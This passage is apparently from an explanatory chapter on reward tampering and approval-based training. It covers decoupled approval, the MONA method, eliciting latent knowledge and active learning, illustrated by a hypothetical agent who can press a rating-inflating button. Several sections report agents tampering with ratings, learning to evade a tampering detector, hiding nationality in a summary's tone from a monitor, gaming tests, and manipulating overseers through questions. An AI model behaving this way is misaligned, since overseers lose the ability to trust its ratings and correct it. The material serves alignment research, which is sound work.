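4. Training changes the policy's parameters θ according to θ ← θ + α*d* ∇ log π(*k* | *s*).

Here ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction that makes *k* more likely, and α sets the size of the change. A high rating therefore makes Arthur more likely to choose the action it asked about, regardless of which action it took. If *k* always equaled *a*, this would be an ordinary policy gradient, one of the standard methods of reinforcement learning.

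The proof that this works assumes that interference adds some amount c*ₛ′* to the rating, and that this amount depends on the new state but not on the query. Leaving out α, the average update is

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + c*ₛ′*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[c*ₛ′*] × E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)]

The last term splits into a product because *s′* depends on the action *a*, and Arthur drew *k* independently of *a*. The second factor of that product is zero:

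E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] = Σ*ₖ* π(*k* | *s*) × ∇π(*k* | *s*) / π(*k* | *s*) = ∇ Σ*ₖ* π(*k* | *s*) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so training can't make all of them more likely at once. A bonus that goes equally to every query therefore has no effect on average, leaving the update that Hugh's true ratings would have produced. The argument fails for ordinary training because the query is the action taken, so the bonus depends on the query.

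Suppose Arthur is equally likely to work or press the button. Its action and its query can then combine in four ways, all equally likely:

| What Arthur does | Rating if it asks about working | Rating if it asks about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Presses the button | 1.80 | 1.05 |
| **Average** | **1.30** | **0.55** |

Ordinary training uses only the ratings of 0.80 for working and 1.05 for pressing, so it favours pressing by 0.25. Decoupled training uses the averages in the bottom row and favours working by 0.75, the true difference between Hugh's opinions. This difference stays the same however often Arthur presses. For example, if he presses nine times in ten, the averages are 1.70 for working and 0.95 for pressing.

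Hugh only has to disapprove of pressing the button when Arthur asks. He doesn't need to have known that it existed. This is an advantage over penalties, which work only on tampering somebody detects.

But the guarantee covers only averages, so single updates can still go wrong. Whenever Arthur happens to press the button and ask about pressing, the 1.05 makes pressing more likely. A stronger button makes these accidents worse. If it added 100, Arthur would need about 18,000 ratings at even odds just to shrink the random error in the averages to the size of the true difference.

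### Buttons that favour themselves

Suppose instead that pressing the button adds 2 only to ratings of pressing, perhaps by playing Hugh a video that praises the button. A query about working now always gets 0.80. A query about pressing gets 0.05 if Arthur worked and 2.05 if it pressed, which averages 1.05 at even odds. These are the numbers that ordinary training used with the original button, and decoupled training now favours pressing too.

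Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing* and accept that their assumption rules them out. They think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. The assumption seems plausible for interference that puts Hugh in a generous mood, but much less plausible for interference that changes what he believes about the action itself.

The result depends heavily on how often Arthur already presses. If it presses with probability *q*, queries about pressing earn 0.05 + 2*q* on average, which exceeds the 0.80 for working only when *q* is above 0.375. If Arthur starts out pressing one time in ten, pressing earns only 0.25, so training makes it rarer still, whereas starting at even odds leads Arthur to press more and more. Christiano's Arthur had a similar tipping point, but that one depended on how likely Arthur *thought* it was to interfere. Uesato and colleagues suspect that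 decoupling can keep working as long as self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it. If they are right, developers should keep Arthur away from the button early on, even with decoupled ratings.

A button might also replace every rating with the same number. If a press turns all ratings into 1 and Arthur is equally likely to work or press, the average ratings are 0.90 for working and 0.525 for pressing. Training still favours working, but by only half the true difference. If Arthur always pressed, every rating would be 1 and Arthur could learn nothing from them.

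A change to the algorithm that looks harmless can bring back the incentive to tamper. Uesato and colleagues also tested a version based on *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In their test problem, an honest action deserved a rating of 1, and a tampering action deserved 0 but added 10 to whatever rating the agent received. Without an extra correction, tampering had the higher estimate on almost every step.

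The cause was a correlation between the agent's actions and its queries that built up during training. While the estimates favoured tampering, the agent usually tampered and usually asked about tampering, so the inflated ratings went into the estimate for tampering. Whenever the estimate for honesty became the higher one, the agent began acting honestly and asking about honesty. The ratings were then no longer inflated, and the estimate for honesty fell again. The correction gives more weight to queries that the agent rarely makes.

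The researchers ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. The honest action was ahead more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs with the correction, 15 runs without it, and no runs with ordinary approval training. The policy gradient version needs no such correction, and the honest action was ahead that often in 95 of its runs.

### Apples and blocks in REALab

The main experiments took place in REALab, the simulated 3D world that stores each rating as the distance between two blocks. In the *Unlock Door* task, an agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door, which gives it access to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first.

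A neural network played the overseer. It had learned from the true rewards how valuable each action was, and it made no attempt to punish tampering. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, with these results:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
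| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Direct access to the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came before any decoupling. The agents trained on ordinary approval considered only the rating of their next action, so they had no reason to look for the blocks. They gathered apples until they happened to come across a block, threw it to get a high reading, and went back to gathering. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering. The policy gradient version tampered no more often than the agent that had nothing to gain from the blocks.

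The detector was a network that recognised tampering, penalised it and ended the episode when it put the probability of tampering above 50 per cent. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

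In another task, *Seek-Avoid*, the researchers gave the agents an overseer that had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval-trained agents then tampered in 3 per cent of episodes or fewer, with or without decoupling, compared with 68 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. In some tasks, an overseer who recognises tampering may therefore be enough without decoupling. The researchers also randomly generated 1,000 small abstract problems in which the bonuses for tampering were larger than the true rewards. Decoupled approval came within 20 per cent of the overseer's own performance in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35 per cent.

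These results are encouraging, particularly because the blocks in REALab don't satisfy the assumption behind the proof. But the simulated overseer was accurate and tireless. A real Hugh can't rate 100 million actions, although Uesato and colleagues point out that earlier approval-trained agents learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Decoupling also makes Hugh's job harder, because he has to imagine the consequences of an action the agent didn't take.

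### MONA and plans that take several steps

Decoupled approval protects a rating from the action Arthur has just taken. *MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with a different problem, in which early steps prepare the ground for a high score later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to maximise

r*ᴵ*(*s*, *a*) + r*ᴬ*(*s*, *a*)

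where r*ᴵ* is the immediate reward and r*ᴬ* is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later on. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the actual later rewards instead. Under MONA, a step that secretly prepares a hack earns nothing extra when the hack pays off, so training strengthens it only if the step looked good to the overseer in the first place.

MONA still rewards interference that works within one step. Its developers consider this the easier problem, since a single step gives the agent fewer ways to trick people and less chance to reach situations that people don't understand.

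MONA was tested in three settings. In each, one agent was trained with MONA and another in the ordinary way. Both received the same ratings, but only the ordinary agent's early steps got credit for later rewards.

A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it scored low on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on the good tests.

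In one task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

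The ordinary agent did better than that, even though the monitor found almost no references to nationality in its summaries. The agent's decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. It described the finances of an English applicant more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one, and used the tone to decide. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

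The *Camera Dropbox* gridworld, in which the agent can tamper with a camera, is the closest of the three to Arthur's button. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. The episode ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but it can push a box into the camera's line of sight, deliver the other box undetected, and then deliver the first. The second box adds 1 and the step penalties for the detour can't exceed 0.50, so the hack earns more reward whenever there is time for it.

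The researchers based approval on the value of each position to an agent that plays as intended. With accurate approval, an agent that planned one step at a time delivered a single box, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. Random errors in the approval made short-sighted agents fail more often. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning horizon that gave good performance without hacking.

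A neural network trained with PPO gave similar results. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final figures from the data that the developers had released:

| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks, because one of the developers' three ordinary runs never learned to hack. Another of their experiments is stronger evidence that MONA changes what training rewards. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. That agent had already found the hack, so the improvement can't have come from MONA preventing the agent from discovering it.

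### How approval can bring the incentive back

MONA depends on where the overseer's forecast comes from. The developers describe six possibilities, starting with the safest:

| How the overseer judges a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help him finish the task himself | Rejects plans he couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | Rejects plans whose value he can't see |
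| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task himself, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the score | The agent can nudge him into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent has nearly the same incentives as in ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real and uses the score | This is ordinary training |

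They demonstrated the fourth weakness with the loan applications. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used its result as the approval, instead of asking a model to judge the summary. The agent learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy detected it. Training one step at a time didn't prevent this, because the approval already contained the outcome.

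Human forecasts can have the same flaw. In episode 43 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan raised this with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, building on a 2020 argument by the researcher Richard Ngo. Filan imagined an AI that happens to make a slightly toxic chemical that puts him in a good mood. He foresees that he will be pleased with the result, so he gives the AI a good rating now. The AI then learns to make the chemical a little stronger.

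Lindner accepted that MONA wouldn't prevent this, and described the problem as future reward leaking into present approval. Filan pointed out that the danger depends on how much the overseer can foresee. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score won't reward the plan, and one who sees that the score comes from something bad will reject it. The danger arises when the overseer foresees the score but not how the AI will get it. Lindner thought this combination unlikely, although he agreed that a prediction market could produce it. Filan suggested that delegation could too. Hugh might know that a company Arthur has hired will meet its target without knowing how it will do so.

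Hugh has to rate what he thinks of Arthur's plan. If he instead rates how pleased he expects to be afterwards, he is predicting recorded approval, and Arthur can earn a good rating by planning to interfere with him.

### What MONA costs

A MONA agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can see, so it may miss some excellent ones. MONA's developers give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Human experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on those experts' approval would probably never have learned to play it.

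Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example less damaging than it sounds. Lee took the move seriously when he saw it, and the commentators found it unusual but not foolish. Go programs have also found opening moves that look bad to people until they see the next ten or so moves. Strong players given time to analyse might therefore approve of many moves they would never have thought of. Lindner made the same point about research, where he often recognises a good proposal he couldn't have come up with. Filan proposed training a Go program with MONA on a good amateur's judgement, to see how far it would surpass that amateur.

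In theory, MONA need not lose performance relative to an expert. If the overseer's approval is the reward that the expert would go on to collect from the next position, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. This is because at each step it can pick a better action than the expert would, judged by how well the expert would do from there. If the approval comes from an ideal player, the MONA agent is ideal too. But performance here is measured by the specified reward, so the result is only as good as that reward.

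Developers can also give up some safety for performance by making each step longer. Lindner noted that language models trained on ratings of single replies already learn in roughly this way. For an agent doing a day's research, he suggested rating its approach after about an hour. He would make each step as long as possible without giving the agent time to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. In a version of the camera game where blocking the view took more boxes, agents could plan further ahead before they began to hack, but developers of a real system won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes.

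There has been little testing outside the original settings. Lindner said the project had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations but hadn't. Heath returned to the camera game and replaced the accurate approval with a learned one, calculated as the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it delivered a single box as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely manages to do anything has little opportunity to hack, so the result is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

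The first experiment also doesn't fully explain why MONA worked. Easy tests are just as correct as thorough ones, so Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write easy ones. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably rated thorough ones slightly higher, although its instructions didn't mention this. The researchers hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. If a hack's first step gets exactly the same rating as honest work, MONA gives the agent no reason to choose one over the other.

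In 2025 the developers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could still detect and fix most reward hacking. That advice has dated quickly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports that modern agents often cheat and explicitly reason about fooling the grader. But one of its main examples is writing the answers to the tests into the code. An agent can do that in a single step, and the MONA agents sometimes did, so the developers had to discourage it separately with a penalty for long code.

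### Why both concepts survive

From decoupled ratings of the four combinations of working and pressing, Arthur can infer that Hugh's opinion of pressing is 0.05 and that the button adds 1. It can't separate the two with ordinary ratings. If it had seen only 0.80 and 1.05, it might have concluded that Hugh liked the button. But knowing Hugh's opinion and the button's effect doesn't determine which one Arthur cares about, and all four ratings are still entries in the record.

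Decoupled training also corrects only Arthur's answers to queries. Arthur's actions improve because the same policy produces both. If Arthur could tell queries from actions, perhaps because queries arrived in a different format, it could choose work whenever Hugh was going to rate the choice and press the button whenever it was acting, and no rating would count against the presses. Uesato and colleagues avoid this by drawing the answer and the action from the same policy in the same state. Christiano avoids it by deciding whether to review A's proposal only after A has made it. It may be harder to hide the difference from a language model that has read about how developers train such systems.

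MONA has a similar limit. Lindner agreed with Filan that it addresses bad behaviour that training rewards, not bad aims that a model had from the start. The MONA paper likewise warns that a model might pursue hacks because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere, even if reinforcement learning never encouraged them. The method could correct the agent that blocked the camera because that agent kept doing so during training, but it would not have corrected an agent that waited until training was over.

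Uesato and colleagues list as an open question whether an agent might still have an incentive to tamper after training in which good checks had prevented all tampering. If Arthur seeks recorded approval, it can work honestly throughout such training, because honest work earns the best ratings available. These schemes remove the reward for interference, but Arthur still learns whichever concept it would have learned without that reward.

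## Finding cases where the concepts disagree and asking people about them

Decoupled approval and MONA can keep Arthur from being rewarded for interference, but they don't determine what he takes approval to be. A more direct approach is to find a situation in which the two concepts predict different ratings, describe it to Hugh, and train Arthur on his answer. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses the general problem under the name *inductive ambiguity identification*. The aim is a system that notices when its training data fit several concepts and asks which one people meant.

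### The tank classifier

Their example is an old story in which the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well that the researchers become suspicious. They find that all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network has learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

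The story is a parable and probably never happened. Gwern's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 that differ on the weather, the time of day and even whether the tanks were compared with empty forest or with other tanks. Gwern traces the story to a question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. The research he was asking about didn't have the flaw in its data.

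The parable is still useful because its photographs leave out an informative case. Someone looking through them could notice that none shows a Soviet tank under cloud, and ask how to classify one. The answer would settle whether the army cared about tanks or brightness. Arthur's ratings have a similar gap, because they cover working and idling but not pressing the button.

### Four steps

A system that fills such gaps could work like this:

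1. Keep several concepts that fit the ratings so far, with a probability for each.
2. Search for a case on which they predict different ratings.
3. Describe the case to an overseer whom the agent hasn't influenced, without carrying it out.
4. Raise the probability of the concepts that predicted the answer, lower the others, and search again.

Ordinary training doesn't do the first step, because it produces one network that follows one rule. Yudkowsky's *inductive ambiguity*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, suggests stopping the algorithm from learning the concept it has already found, to see whether it can learn a different one from the same data. With the tank photographs, a developer could adjust every picture to the same brightness and train again. If the new network still sorted them correctly, there would be at least two concepts to ask about.

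The agent also has to look for cases where different concepts disagree, not just cases that refine the boundary of one concept. Yudkowsky imagines a classifier that has already settled on brightness and shows its user random patterns of medium brightness. The confused user answers "not a tank" every time, so the classifier concludes that only very bright pictures count. Arthur could likewise ask Hugh about a thousand mediocre essays and learn to predict his scores precisely without asking about the button.

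### Learners that can say "I don't know"

In *active learning*, a system chooses its own training questions. It keeps every hypothesis that gave the data a high enough probability, and requests labels that will eliminate some of them. In the tank story, it might request a label for a photograph of an American tank on a sunny day.

*Knows What It Knows* (KWIK) learning has a stricter aim, which MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes as a game. Each case has a true answer between 0 and 1, given by some rule in a known set. The learner can either estimate the answer, and lose the game if it is wrong by more than a margin ε, or say "ambiguous" and see a label that depends on the true answer. It has to avoid losing without saying "ambiguous" too often, so it gives an estimate only when all the rules that have fit the labels well so far agree to within ε.

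Suppose ε is 0.1 and Arthur is considering two rules, intended and recorded approval, with scores capped at 1. Both rules give working a score of 0.80, so Arthur can answer. They give pressing the button 0.05 and 1, respectively, so he has to say "ambiguous" and ask. If people always gave the exact answer, each question would eliminate at least one rule, and a learner with 100 rules would need at most 99 questions.

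These guarantees depend on assumptions that are doubtful for Arthur:

- **The right rule is in the set.** A learner can't find intended approval if none of its hypotheses is intended approval. MIRI has studied a weaker assumption, that the learner's starting beliefs give every possibility at least some fixed fraction of the probability it deserves. Early results were promising in some settings.
- **The rules are simple.** In 2016, researchers had efficient KWIK methods only for small sets of rules and for linear rules with few variables. Neural networks are neither.
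- **New cases resemble old ones.** Most active learning needs this, although KWIK doesn't. Taylor and colleagues point out that the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they knew about the classifier. Arthur's own actions determine which cases come up, so the resemblance could break down without any enemy.
- **Some errors are acceptable.** *Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible labels that includes the true one, say, 95 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 actions, that allows 500 misses, and one successful press might be too many.

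KWIK also assumes that the labels come from the true rule. If Arthur can alter the labels, the game proceeds the same way but converges on the rule that produced the altered labels.

### Acting only on what every concept approves

A cautious system might not need an answer. Taylor and colleagues discuss a machine that has to make screwdrivers, given 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. The simplest concept that fits the examples might include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make. The narrowest would include only the 10,000 example screwdrivers. Taylor and colleagues want a *conservative concept* between these two, and suggest that it could consist of the things the system classifies as unambiguously screwdrivers.

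Arthur could apply this by giving each action the lowest rating that any surviving concept predicts. Working scores 0.80, idling 0.20 and pressing 0.05, so he works, even if he never finds out which concept Hugh meant. But he also turns down any unfamiliar plan that even one mistaken concept rates poorly, and he loses the protection if he ever discards intended approval.

Christiano (2016) doubted that conservative concepts needed separate research. Discussing how an AI might learn to make a safe burrito, he argued that if people have a process that can identify burritos, an agent that can learn the idea "definitely a burrito" will use it to get a high score. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the agent couldn't bypass by seizing the reward channel or by using poisons unknown to the judge's builders. Christiano replied that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful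 than the agent. If it checked 1 per cent of the burritos, it could use 50 times as much computing power on each. He still considered finding a reliable strategy for the judge the biggest open problem in his approach.

A stronger judge helps with hidden poison, but Yudkowsky's worry about the reward channel remains. If an agent can press a button that gives it a high score, then pressing the button is one of the actions that "definitely gets a high score."

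### What one answer is worth

Suppose someone describes the button to Hugh and asks whether pressing it would be good or bad. If approval means Hugh's opinion of the action, he will answer "bad" with a probability of, say, 95 per cent, allowing for misreading. Arthur is also considering a cruder concept, that anything which raises the score is good, and under it the probability of "bad" is only 5 per cent.

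Hugh answers "bad", which multiplies the odds in favour of his opinion by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If Arthur began with even odds, he is now 95 per cent sure. If he began at 1,000 to 1 against, three such answers, if independent, would multiply the odds by 6,859, to about 7 to 1 in favour. Asking Hugh the same question three times adds little evidence, because the same misunderstanding could affect every answer. It is better to ask once each about the button, a flattering message and a deleted file.

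Active learners often measure how useful a question is by how much uncertainty they expect the answer to remove. If the two concepts start out equally likely, the agent needs 1 bit of information to be certain which is right. The question about the button provides about 0.71 bits on average, while the question about working provides none because both concepts predict the answer "good".

### The concept that survives

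This calculation left out a more sophisticated concept, that approval is whatever reviewers finally record. An Arthur who holds it knows that nobody has pressed the button while Hugh is reading a description of it, and therefore also expects the record to contain "bad". He expects 1.05 only when someone actually presses it. If all three concepts start out equally likely, one answer has this effect:

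| What Arthur might take approval to be | Chance of the label "bad" | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh's opinion of the action | 95% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| Anything that raises the score | 5% | 33.3% | 2.6% |
| Whatever reviewers finally record | 95% | 33.3% | 48.7% |

The answer has nearly ruled out the crude concept, but the other two concepts, Hugh's opinion and the final record, are still equally likely. A thousand more such answers wouldn't make either more likely than the other, because every answer becomes a record.

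*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses a version of this problem in which an AI guards a diamond. The AI picks actions by predicting what a camera will show, and some actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The developers train another part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. The reporter could turn out to be a *direct translator*, which puts the AI's knowledge into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in every scene that people understand. If a person ever labels a scene wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better because it also predicts the mistake.

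Real interference doesn't help separate the two concepts, because successful attempts come with corrupted labels. The only correctly labelled attempts are ones somebody noticed, and Arthur could reasonably learn from them to avoid getting caught.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) faces the same difficulty. It proposes training agents on "distinguishing levels", where the intended goal and a substitute lead to different behaviour. Developers don't need to know these levels in advance, but the method assumes that the reward there reliably favours the intended goal. The paper acknowledges that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. With Arthur's button, the distinguishing level is the one in which the agent can change the reward.

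Taylor and colleagues consider a way to do without the label. Suppose people have trained a system to put a sandwich in a room, using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when they see food. The system could instead put up a photograph of a sandwich, place a rock on the scale and trick the person. All the readings would be the same, but moving the camera would reveal the photograph. A system that compares situations by what it would observe next could tell the rock from the sandwich. This fails if the system plugs itself into a virtual world where every later observation is fake. Taylor and colleagues suggest also considering how the situation came about, but they had not worked the idea out.

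### Invented cases and staged tampering

Developers can get a correct label for a trick if they make sure it never fools the person labelling it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) presents an algorithm, ReQueST, that generates behaviour from scratch for a user to score. A model of the environment keeps the examples realistic enough to understand. Hugh could watch a simulated Arthur press a simulated button, and Hugh could then enter a score of 0.05, even though nobody has ever pressed the real button. This safely rules out the crude concept, but an Arthur who predicts whatever reviewers will record will also predict 0.05.

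Christiano and colleagues describe a stronger test, in which a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool other people. The operator knows what happened, so the operator supplies the label. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 90 and 17 finds no sign that anyone has used them and sees nothing wrong, but the operator still labels the case as tampering.

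An observer who checks three of the 100 weaknesses at random will find the right one 3 per cent of the time. If Arthur thinks approval is whatever such an observer records, he expects the label "bad" with a probability of about 3 per cent. If he thinks approval depends on what really happened, that probability is 95 per cent. A "bad" label in one staged case therefore shifts the odds by about 32 to 1 in favour of the second concept.

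Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample: a reporter could imitate a person who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would predict the operator's labels perfectly but still give wrong answers about tampering too complicated for anybody to understand. They conclude that better data alone won't solve the problem in the worst case, and turn to ways of making training favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data equally well.

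Their standard is deliberately strict, in that one plausible failure is enough to reject a method. By a more practical standard, staged tampering is quite useful. The concept it fails to rule out differs from intended approval only on tricks that no person could have devised or recognised, so it is much less dangerous than the one it eliminates. How long this remains reassuring depends on how far the agent's abilities exceed those of the people staging the tricks.

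A related proposal, from the discussion of Armstrong's post on prohibitions, is to label as bad the actions that fool the scoring program and train on them. Taylor and colleagues mention that people find it hard to label very strange cases correctly, and that even after a neural network has trained on many such adversarial examples, others still fool it.

### Reward models that register doubt

Recent work has made parts of the four-step procedure practical. During RLHF, a language model starts to produce answers unlike the ones people compared, and the reward model's scores for these answers are often unreliable. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, and describes two common ways to handle answers with uncertain scores: lowering their reward and leaving them out of training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction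 to estimate the uncertainty of each score, and takes that estimate into account when training the language model.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model to compare most pairs of answers and send the pairs with uncertain results to a stronger but more expensive language model. On standard tests, this did significantly better than sending the same number of pairs at random. The method saves money, but the judge is another automated grader, so its verdict is evidence about Hugh's opinion only if it correctly interprets what Hugh meant.

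Some methods learn several reward functions at once. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), the share of reward functions that prefer an answer should match the share of people who do. If 30 per cent of people prefer the shorter of two replies, so should 30 per cent of the functions. The paper proves that a small set of functions can represent varied preferences accurately. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several specialised reward models, which together predicted inconsistent preferences more reliably than a single model did on simulated robot tasks.

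Both methods represent disagreement between people, which is a different problem from Arthur's. If everyone who reads about the button calls it bad, all the reward functions can agree while the ambiguity between intended and recorded approval remains.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a closer match to the procedure, from robotics. In its example, a person teaches a robot to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot identifies the features the teacher neglected, discards what it had inferred about them, and asks the teacher to choose between two movements that differ in those features. In simulation, this method earned 13.0 per cent more reward than standard active learning after five questions, and 30.8 per cent more in the best case. It also helped in a study with 12 participants.

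The participants watched simulated movements because it would have been unsafe for a robot to carry out arbitrary ones. A safety filter would have removed the bad movements, and a reward model trained only on acceptable behaviour tends to overrate behaviour that people would reject. This is a good argument for showing Hugh invented cases of tampering. But the robot could ask about distance to people only because distance was on its list of features, so Arthur would need a feature something like "who controls the score" to ask about tampering.

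Human answers are also messier than simulated ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests methods that ask about cases on which candidate reward functions disagree. When the labels came from a crowd, none of the methods did better than picking questions at random, perhaps because the people wanted different things. *CLARIFY* (2025) finds that people answer less clearly and less accurately when two options are close in value, and it gets better results by choosing questions whose options differ more clearly. Hugh may therefore have trouble judging a report that is only slightly too flattering, though he will have none with the button.

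A set of reward models can flag pressing the button only if their scores for it differ. After a few successful presses, they may all have learned the same inflated score. One defence is to split the ratings into 21 parts, train a model on each, and reject any action that at least one model scores low. Twenty corrupted ratings can affect at most 20 parts, so at least one model is trained only on uncorrupted ratings. That model must still have learned enough to score the press low, and the rule will also reject many good actions.

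### Questions that sway the person who answers

If Arthur chooses the questions, asking them gives him another way to interfere. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that an AI whose goals involve dealing with people has a reason, by default, to influence them. For example, it will expect to do better when its users give it easier instructions. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists deciding what to ask first and not manipulating the user among the standard difficulties with such questions.

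Small changes in the wording of a question can change people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers changed the question they asked people who were comparing behaviours, and the answers shifted towards whichever way of judging the researchers had chosen. They did this to make the answers fit the learning algorithm's assumptions, and the reward functions learned from those answers often improved.

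Merker and colleagues put every participant through four conditions, and in two of them they also named the neglected feature and asked people to focus on it. This made the questions easier to answer and improved what the robot learned, although one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give that feature compared with the others. In their simulations, anything outside the person's attention has no effect on the answer. An agent could exploit that by describing the button as a way to complete the score sheet and asking Hugh to concentrate on whether the sheet is complete.

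*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines two levels of protection. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't push it towards the reward function it prefers, and *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on the environment and not on what the agent does. Only an uninfluenceable process makes manipulation impossible. Suppose Hugh is equally likely to allow or forbid a shortcut. If Arthur tosses a coin and talks Hugh into whichever answer comes up, he hasn't favoured either answer, but the result no longer reflects what Hugh thought.

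Developers can get closer to this by writing the questions themselves, or by fixing the format and having a separate system select the cases. Arthur then doesn't control the wording. This doesn't help if Arthur has already influenced Hugh during their other work, so the answers should come from someone who hasn't dealt with Arthur.

### Whether the system would want to ask

Commenting on the Arbital article, Christiano wrote that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could probably predict what a person would say about two proposed ways of classifying an unfamiliar picture. The question therefore seemed to him to be "about motivation rather than inductive capability", and he thought researchers might be working on the wrong part of the problem. He preferred to build systems that respect people's wishes about how the systems reason, including when to stop and ask.

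To see why motivation matters, suppose Arthur thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Hugh wants the button pressed, perhaps as a test, in which case Hugh would rate pressing at 1. Otherwise Hugh would rate it at 0.05. Working is worth 0.80, and asking subtracts 0.01 from the result.

If Arthur seeks intended approval, he gets 0.80 by working without asking. Asking lets him press the button if Hugh wants him to and work if Hugh doesn't, which is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.81, so he asks. If he seeks recorded approval, he understands the ambiguity just as well, but the button adds 1 to Hugh's rating, so pressing it gets him either 2 or 1.05. Both are more than 0.80, so no answer could change his choice, and asking would only lose him 0.01.

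A developer can have a separate program flag the doubtful cases, so that people are asked about them whether or not the agent wants to ask. But the program then has to find those cases without help from the agent, which may understand them best.

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a fuller copy of the same article, includes an objection to Christiano's proposal. If a system has to learn from examples what a "user" is and what a user wants, its designers can't assume that it already knows these things whenever it meets an ambiguity. The reply accepts this and suggests using easier, earlier inferences to guide harder ones, with careful thought about how far to trust the lowest levels. If Arthur had learned that "Hugh" means "whoever enters the scores", he might ask every question he was supposed to, but direct them to anyone who had taken over Hugh's keyboard.

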